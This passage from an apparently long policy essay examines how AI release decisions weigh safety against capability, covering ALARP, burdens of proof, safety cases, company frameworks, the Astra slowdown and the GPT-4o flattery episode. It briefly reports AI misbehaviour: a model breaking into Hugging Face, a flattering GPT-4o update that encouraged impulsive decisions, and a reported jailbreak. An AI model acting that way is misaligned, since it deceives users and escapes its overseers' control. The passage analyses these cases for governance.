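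Reasonableness can also be stricter than feasibility. Even after a developer has taken every feasible precaution, releasing a system would be unreasonable if it were still too dangerous for the good it does.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged that companies have an interest in resolving doubts in their own favor. They therefore suggested a compromise, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which gives more weight to safety than to cost, and wanted regulators and affected groups to help decide which risks are acceptable. Their evidence from medical devices supports the claim that the rule's phrase "as far as possible" confused manufacturers and encouraged them to hide their reasoning. It doesn't show that devices became less safe or that useful ones left the market.

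The Parliament's wording only partly solves the problem, because a court that reads "technically feasible" literally would still ignore cost. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) reads ALARP into the final text. He places prohibited uses such as social scoring in HSE's unacceptable region and high-risk systems in its tolerable region. In his reading, developers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

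This reading would make Article 9 workable, but the Act does not mention gross disproportion, and the source Teichmann cites for it is an article about investment risk. Other parts of Article 9 support him better, because they require "appropriate and targeted" measures and cover only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A court could therefore accept some limit on cost without adopting the British standard of gross disproportion.

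Teichmann also notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms to rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The disproportion formula requires cost and benefit to be in the same unit. A developer can estimate the cost of making a hiring system less biased, but there is no agreed price for an unfair rejection, so the comparison would have to rest on judgment.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

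The £5 million benefit in the example depends on knowing that the safer variant cuts the yearly chance of an accident by half a percentage point. Nuclear engineers can estimate such a reduction partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. No comparable record exists for a catastrophe caused by AI.

HSE tells owners with poor data to repeat the calculation using different assumptions. If experts thought the safer variant might reduce the chance by between 0.001 and 1 percentage point, the benefit would be between £10,000 and £10 million a year. The cost would be 2,000 times the lowest benefit and twice the highest. With a factor of 10, the developer could refuse the safer variant at the lowest estimate but would have to choose it at the highest.

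Working backwards is sometimes more useful. If $C$ is the yearly cost, $D$ the damage and $F$ the disproportion factor, the developer must choose the safer variant when it reduces the yearly probability by at least

$$\frac{C}{F \times D}$$

With a cost of £20 million, damage of £1 billion and a factor of 10, the threshold is a 0.2 percentage point reduction in the probability of the damage. People might be able to agree on whether a safeguard achieves that reduction, even if they can't agree on its exact size. For a catastrophe with damage of £1 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 in 500,000, which is far too small for any test to detect.

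At that scale the formula can justify almost any safeguard or release. A defender of the baseline could reply that the more capable model has a 1 in 500,000 chance of helping scientists stop a pandemic that would do as much damage. Neither side could prove its number, and raising the disproportion factor would not help them agree.

ALARP can still produce a decision because the owner has to adopt a safety measure by default. A developer that can't estimate the benefit can't easily show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so it has to choose the safer variant. The duty covers only reasonably foreseeable risks, not disasters that someone has merely imagined. But the default doesn't help much in choosing between two expensive safeguards when nobody knows which one reduces the risk more, so a developer could spend a lot on the less effective one.

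A minimum level has the same weakness if the regulator expresses it as a probability, but the regulator can express it in other ways. Nuclear regulators also require plants to withstand a specified set of accidents, and an AI regulator could require a classifier to withstand a specified set of attacks. Testers can check whether it does without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. The danger is that the list will be incomplete. The tsunami that flooded Fukushima was more than twice as high as the one the plant's owner had planned for, and people who attack AI models search for methods the developer did not expect.

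## Who has to prove what, and how convincingly

Tests of a new model are often inconclusive. The 1,000-task test in the worked non-inferiority example could not establish whether the safer variant was good enough, so whichever side had the burden of proof would have lost.

The burden of proof has two parts, which can fall on different people. In American law, the burden of production is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a law could require a developer to test its model and hand over the results, but allow the release unless a regulator proved that the model was dangerous. The developer would then have the burden of production, and the regulator would have the burden of persuasion.

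The standard of proof is a separate choice. American courts decide most civil cases on whether a claim is more likely true than not, but a jury can convict someone of a crime only if it has no reasonable doubt.

### Deriving the standard from the cost of errors

One way to choose a standard is to compare the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is unacceptable, $H$ the harm of wrongly releasing it, and $B$ the benefit people lose if the developer wrongly withholds it. Releasing the model has an expected cost of $pH$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. The developer should release it only if $pH < (1-p)B$, which means

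$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If $H$ is nine times $B$, the limit is 10%. In 1968, the legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

| Probability that the model is unacceptable | Developer must show it is below 10% | Regulator must show it is above 50% |
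|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | Release |
| 30% | No release | Release |
| 70% | No release | No release |

The two rules give different results only between 10% and 50%. A limit of 50% would make sense if both mistakes were equally bad. When $H$ is nine times $B$, releasing a model at 30% has an expected loss of $2.7B$, compared with $0.7B$ for withholding it.

Tests can move a model from one row of the table to another, but a clean result is worth only as much as the test's ability to find trouble. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being unacceptable before testing. Testers then attack it for a month and find nothing. If they would have caught 80% of unacceptable models and never condemned an acceptable one, the probability falls to

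$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

and the developer may release the model. If they would have caught only half of the unacceptable models, the probability falls to 18%, and the developer has to keep it back.

$B$ depends on what people would use instead. Suppose the baseline is worth 100 to its users and wrongly releasing it would do harm of 900, so the limit is 100/1000, or 10%. If a safer variant offers 90 of that benefit with none of the harm, withholding the baseline loses only 10, and the limit falls to 10/910, or about 1%. A safer variant that keeps most of the benefit therefore makes releasing the baseline much harder to justify.

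Waiting also gives up less benefit than refusing for good. If $H$ is nine times a year's benefit and one more month of testing would settle the matter, the limit for releasing immediately is again about 1%. On the other hand, $H$ is smaller for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it when something goes wrong, which isn't possible once people have downloaded a model.

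Like the disproportion formula, this one depends on estimates that, for a possible catastrophe, are little more than guesses. People who accept the reasoning but disagree about $H$ will therefore disagree about the standard.

### The developer proves safety

American drug law requires the manufacturer to prove that a new drug is safe and that it works. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, while the drug caused thousands of birth defects in other countries. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works.

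The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had let through under the old rules. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients had taken them for decades because nobody had to prove they worked. But the change may have kept useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. However, the number had already started to fall before 1962.

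*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes a similar rule for high-risk AI. A regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The examples include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The proposal doesn't give a time period for these limits, which matters because 1 in 100,000 per year is much less strict than the same limit over a model's whole life.

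Developers could draw their evidence from the model's behavior, internal workings and training, as well as from the company's security and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues argue that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough to show that a model is safe. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Earlier shuttle flights had landed safely with damaged seals, but Feynman took the damage as a warning that the engineers did not understand the seals.

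A developer can present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer has to show that the chance of its model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is less than 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with tests of dangerous abilities. The safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and the developer has to write a new case when that allowance runs out.

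Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Specialists in older safety-critical industries have criticized safety cases for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize developers for arguing that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test planes didn't crash. If a developer writes a safety case only at the end, it can become "paper safety", which serves only to approve a decision the developer has already made.

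This criticism is fair, but the remedy is harder to apply to AI. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker part will behave, while an AI developer that changes its training data usually has to test the finished model to see the effect. Starting the safety case earlier would still help, because the developer could record why it chose certain data or safeguards before it had a product to defend.

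### The regulator proves danger

For many hazards already in use, American law has put the burden of persuasion on the regulator. Benzene, an ingredient of motor fuels and solvents, causes leukemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, and its policy did not require any evidence that people got leukemia at 10.

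In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new exposure limit. Four justices held that OSHA could not make industry prove that a safe level existed. Three of them added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk.

That standard is less demanding than it sounds because it applies to whether a significant risk exists, not to whether the harm will occur. The opinion suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could be significant. OSHA would have to be more than 50% sure that workers faced that risk, but it would not have to wait for any of them to die. By the same logic, an AI regulator could prove that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

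The main argument for this rule is that almost anything might be dangerous, so a regulator that only had to raise a doubt could ban whatever it liked. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because they will be blamed if they approve a product that kills people, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for one they blocked. In AI, the argument is strongest for models that closely resemble others already in wide use, because experience with those is some evidence about the new one.

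The rule can also delay protection. OSHA did the missing risk assessment and set the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above that level in the meantime would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukemia deaths.

The US ban on asbestos shows how much a regulator may have to prove. After ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989. The law required it to use the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, even though nobody doubted that asbestos causes cancer. The EPA had compared its ban only with doing nothing, and the court said it should also have assessed the less burdensome options in between. The court also faulted the agency for not properly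 checking whether substitutes, such as those used in car brakes, were dangerous.

The second complaint was reasonable, because a ban does little good if the replacement is just as harmful. But an agency that has to evaluate every milder option can spend years on each product, and the EPA hardly used this power for the next 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

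The 2016 law also changed the burden of production. Until then, the EPA generally needed evidence that a chemical might be risky, or that many people were exposed to it, to make a company test it. Companies therefore had little reason to look for problems. The EPA can now order tests more easily, but it still has to show that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it.

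### The user of the dangerous version proves the need for it

Whoever wants the more dangerous version can also be required to prove that the safer one is inadequate. Companies that apply to use the most dangerous chemicals in the EU often have to do this. For AI, a developer might have to show that the safer variant fails at important work before releasing the baseline, or a customer might have to show this when applying for access to the baseline.

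This rule has the advantage of requiring evidence that people can collect. A vaccine laboratory can try 500 of its own tasks on both versions and count the failures, but nobody can run 500 trials of whether a model helps to start a pandemic. The laboratory also knows its own work better than a regulator does. Because a good safer variant reduces the benefit lost by withholding the baseline, it is reasonable to ask people who want the baseline to show what they would lose without it.

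Proving a need for the baseline does not prove that it is safe enough. A laboratory that cannot do its work with the safer variant may also have poor security, and even the safer variant may be too dangerous to release. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their needs. A small company may need the baseline as much as a large one but be unable to pay for the tests to prove it. A regulator could help by providing standard tests for common kinds of work.

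### Whether proving safety is possible

Critics of the developer's burden object that nobody can prove an AI system safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. Simple statistics support part of this objection. If a failure has probability $q$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $q$ of about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A developer that relied on testing alone would need about 300,000 failure-free trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. To show that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10 million per year, it would have to run the model for 30 million years without one. Even these figures are too low, because attackers look for the cases that the trials missed.

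The law rarely requires certainty. The FDA approves drugs that sometimes kill patients. A risk limit of 10% is also far easier to meet than one of 1 in 10 million. A developer can also combine tests with other arguments. It may be easy to show that a small model can't help design a weapon, because it fails even the basic steps. A developer that can't prove its model is safe for the public may still be able to prove it is safe for a few vetted users.

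The objection is much stronger for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. Placing the burden of proof on developers could keep such systems off the market until researchers find a way. Supporters of the rule can defend this if $H$ is large enough, but they should accept that this would be a ban, possibly a long one. The ban would bind only developers within the law's reach, so a less careful rival elsewhere could release a similar model first.

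### Who has the evidence

A developer knows what data it used, which tests it ran and how often its safeguards failed. Outsiders may have access only to the finished model, sometimes for just a few weeks. This is a good reason to give the developer the burden of production, the duty to present evidence, but it does not settle who should lose if the evidence is still inconclusive after everyone has seen it.

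The developer does not have all the evidence. Intelligence agencies may know more about likely attackers, and customers know more about their own work. If a developer withholds a test result, a regulator or court could assume the result was bad. Without such a rule, a developer that does not have to prove safety could benefit from testing as little as possible.

Even a duty to disclose evidence could face a legal challenge in the United States. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may violate the companies' free-speech rights, and describes California as an early test case.

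### The free-speech objection

If the US government tries to block a release, it may bear the burden of persuasion under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing scheme for AI models could count as one. The scheme would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal.

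Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold a careful scheme. If it regulated how developers release models without targeting particular ideas, it might not need all of these safeguards. A rule aimed at specific content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would face a stricter test. The government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and had restricted little more speech than necessary. But in a 2010 case about support for terrorist groups, the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on speech without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

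The objection applies only if a model counts as speech, which courts have not settled. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on distributing files for 3D-printed guns. Judge Krause wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that anyone who invokes the First Amendment for computer code must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas, and that purely functional code is not covered. Another appeals court had treated all source code as protected in 2000. The dispute may reach the Supreme Court, which told New Jersey in September to respond to the gun company's petition, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

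Under Krause's reasoning, a developer would first have to show that releasing its model is a form of expression. Mark and Scher think training algorithms probably qualify, because engineers write and discuss them. A model's parameters probably don't, because they are machine instructions that people cannot read. Text that someone produces with a model has a better claim to protection.

The EFF, a digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as those controls did, because people need these tools to express themselves. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules, as long as the government applied them evenly.

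The Commerce Department had no clear rules about what a developer must prove when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The two sides disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak of Fable was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order "standardless". Without a standard, Anthropic could not know what it had to prove to get the models back.

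None of this prevents a company from choosing to release only the safer variant, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private developers.

### Splitting the burden

Film censorship law offers a way to divide the burden of proof. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a state could require this only if the censor had to either approve the film quickly or go to court and prove that it was not protected speech. An AI law could similarly require developers to submit their models and test results, and give the regulator a short deadline to clear each model or ask a court to block it.

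Even if the government bears the burden of persuasion, the standard of proof could be lower than 50%. If wrongly releasing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, a court could require the regulator to show only that the model is more than 10% likely to be unacceptable. About 1% could be enough for a one-month hold to finish testing, because a short delay puts much less benefit at stake. The regulator would need stronger evidence to extend the hold, so it could not keep a model off the market indefinitely on the suspicion that justified the first month.

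The burden of proof can also shift during a case, as it does in some injury suits. A critic might first have to present credible evidence of a specific danger, such as a jailbreak that others can reproduce. The developer, which knows its safeguards best, would then have to show that the danger is minor or that it has fixed the problem. Developers would not have to rule out every imaginable danger, but this approach would offer little protection against dangers that nobody outside the company had the access or skill to find.

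## How AI companies decide for themselves

A developer's own staff usually make the first judgment on a new model. They follow a frontier safety framework, a published document in which the company explains how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Some governments now require large developers to have a framework, but the company writes it, applies it and can change it.

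All three frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a release, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate how much it could help an attacker. It treats the result as a minimum, since attackers may later find better methods. If the model has reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, staff write a second report, on whether the safeguards would prevent severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

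Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose further safeguards or different conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework doesn't require either to approve it beforehand.

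The panel has little protection if it disagrees with the chief executive. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also make decisions without the panel, so it can't block a release just by delaying its advice, but a chief executive in a hurry can go ahead before it has finished. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, so it would be hard to overrule the panel in secret.

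Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They rely on a Risk Report that internal experts draft and other staff criticize. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, not with every model, but it adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

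The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust is a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint directors to the company's board but does not vote on ordinary releases. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed the policy so that the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

If the Trust makes no request, Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly the whole report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But they normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it, so they can embarrass the company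 but can't stop a release. Anthropic says it may later require the review to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic's employees may be a stronger check. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. They understand the models better than most outsiders. But many own shares in the company and would lose money if a release failed.

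The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches what Google calls a Critical Capability Level. A governance body inside Google has to find the safety case adequate before the company releases the model, and no outside body has a vote in that decision.

### What counts as safe enough

None of the three frameworks states how much capability or revenue the company must give up. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Neither company gives a maximum probability, such as the limit of 1 in 10 million per year in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Two people could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the risk was small enough.

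AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but objected that it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The companies have a reason to be vague, because nobody yet knows which safeguards future models will need. Anthropic's policy used to list the controls required at each level of danger, but Anthropic dropped such lists for future models because it found them too rigid. However, a company can keep its methods flexible and still commit to a result, such as a limit on the probability of disaster.

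Anthropic's standard resembles the balancing step in proportionality, which can justify releasing a dangerous model even when a slightly weaker one would be much safer. Anthropic's list of required contents for a Risk Report does not include a comparison with a safer version the company could have released. Adding one would show readers how much capability Anthropic had refused to give up and why.

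The policy contains something close to a fixed minimum for safeguards against weapons that a person with basic training could make. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as" its first constitutional classifiers, whatever its rivals do. The promise covers only robustness, so a classifier that blocks as many attacks with fewer false positives would satisfy it. This gives Anthropic a reason to reduce false positives but doesn't limit how many its users must accept.

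OpenAI notes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Putting a classifier in front of a model leaves the model's capability intact, but a biologist whose questions the classifier blocks can use less of it. OpenAI also tells the Safety Advisory Group to keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This rule protects the company's product from unnecessary restrictions, but the framework has no matching rule against releasing a more dangerous model when a safer one would be enough.

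### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework applies to models at the "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not specify any, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached the threshold.

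On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI was already under pressure because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

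The slowdown then went further, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. The company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its internal work, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. For example, if Astra used 1,000 processor-hours on a set of tasks, checking it would take about 200 more. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give a total.

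On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the public would get the model soon, but only a limited group of testers would get its full capabilities. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

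Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how the rule is read. If "halt" means stopping all development until the missing standard exists, OpenAI didn't do that. But the rule may not have applied in early August, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. It wrote stricter requirements before reaching that conclusion. The framework leaves such questions of interpretation to OpenAI.

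Outside experts disagreed about how much the slowdown achieved. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Adam Gleave, head of the safety organization FAR.AI, said the new measures were probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI carried them out well. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy replied, in effect, that a company can't improvise its way through a crisis, saying "Pacing buys time, not safety". The missing Critical standard supports Rosen's view. Still, OpenAI accepted weeks of delay though no rule specified how long to wait. It also had a strong interest in the delay, since a model that escapes its test environment can also damage the company's own systems.

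### When a rival releases first

A company may have less reason to hold back a dangerous model if a similar one is already available. Suppose ten criminal groups are trying to build a weapon, and each has a 10% chance of success with a rival's unprotected model, so one group succeeds on average. If the company releases an equally capable model without safeguards and all ten groups switch to it, the average is still one. The groups are now using the company's model, but its marginal risk is zero because the release did not change the expected number of successes.

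Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in some area and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

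Marginal risk also affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions, where those conditions don't apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a new model without invoking the clause.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the change as toning down a promise to pause development.

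Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models that could largely automate AI research in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic may also pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

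If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk while industry-wide risk is high, the report has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. These precautions are sensible because they demand the most scrutiny for the argument that is easiest to abuse. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role.

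Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, when it warned that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

The argument for these clauses is that a company that holds back alone may achieve little. If attackers can use an equally capable model elsewhere, a strict classifier still blocks honest chemists but no longer prevents many attacks. Its benefit would then be close to zero, so under the British rule of gross disproportion the company could refuse it. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

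The main objection is that every company can make this argument about the others. Suppose companies A and B each have a dangerous model ready to release. Releasing either one would create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and attackers would gain nothing more from having both than from having one.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0% | 1% |
| A releases | 1% | 1% |

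If company A expects company B to release its model, A's marginal risk from releasing its own is zero. B can reason the same way about A. Both release their models, and the world faces a 1% risk that they could have avoided by holding back. Each company's arithmetic is correct, so better analysis inside each company won't solve the problem. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion and would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

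OpenAI's clause avoids the worst version of this because it applies to what a rival has done, not what it might do. Its requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But both could still lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer. If they block 95% of attacks and a third company blocks 50%, each could drop to 51% and remain more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might stop them, but OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is meaningful. Ten increases that each seem too small to matter could add up to a large one, as can happen when each new drug is slightly worse than the last.

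The marginal-risk argument is strongest when the rival's model is free to download, because nobody can withdraw it. It is weaker when the rival runs the model on its own computers, because the rival could later fix or withdraw it, and the company that relaxed its safeguards would then be the main source of danger. The argument is weakest when it relies on a prediction about what rivals will do. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others push ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

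### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

Users can also push a company towards the less safe version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an account of the episode on May 2.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and went ahead with the release. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, began to withdraw it on April 28, and later said the release was "the wrong call".

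The user trials were poor evidence because they relied on user approval, as part of the training had. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the training that limited flattery. A trial that asks users which version they like will favor a model that has learned to please them. The older, safer version had a safety tax when measured by user approval, but users who kept it would have missed mostly flattery that did them no good.

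The Preparedness Framework offered no protection here, because it covers only severe harm in a few fields. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers that could block a release under the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Keeping it would probably have made no difference, since the category was meant to catch mass manipulation, not a flattering chatbot. OpenAI promised afterward to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

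OpenAI again faced protests from many users in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a model it had trained to flatter less. Some described the loss of GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

The protest shows that some people valued GPT-4o enough to demand it, but it is weak evidence that users in general want a less safe model. The people who complained were not a representative sample. They also objected to losing a familiar tool without warning, and GPT-5 had technical problems at its launch. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the demand, because users on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. A small group can therefore be very attached to the less safe version while most other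 users hardly notice the change.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that gives up revenue for safety may also have to justify this to its shareholders. Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its business affects. They may accept lower profits for safety. The law doesn't specify how much lower, and only shareholders can sue if the directors ignore the public benefit.

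Anthropic's SEC filing warns of an existential risk to humanity, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and other press accounts. Warning investors that a product may be dangerous does not commit a company to selling less of it.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow the development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry did. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI, which gives shareholders a reason to oppose a long pause. This is consistent with the competitor clauses in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

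Anthropic could afford a considerable safety tax in the short term. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its available money at $131 billion. A safeguard that reduced sales by 1% would have cost it about $168 million in that quarter. But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, nearly twelve times a year's revenue at that rate. It has to grow quickly to pay for this, so a delay that looks affordable now could be much harder to accept later.

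Some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another told Axios that the warnings were credible and that few others in the industry could speak so openly. Outside shareholders could complain about an expensive safeguard, but they probably could not make Anthropic drop it. According to Mowshowitz, the founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company until enough of them leave, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

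## How governments set the standard before and after release

Governments can represent the people outside the company whom a dangerous model could harm, which directors and shareholders do not. The European Union, the United States and some American states now have rules for the most capable models. None of these rules sets a maximum probability of disaster, and the developer usually still makes the first decision about whether to deploy a model.

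| Regime | Who decides | When | By what test | Does lost capability count? |
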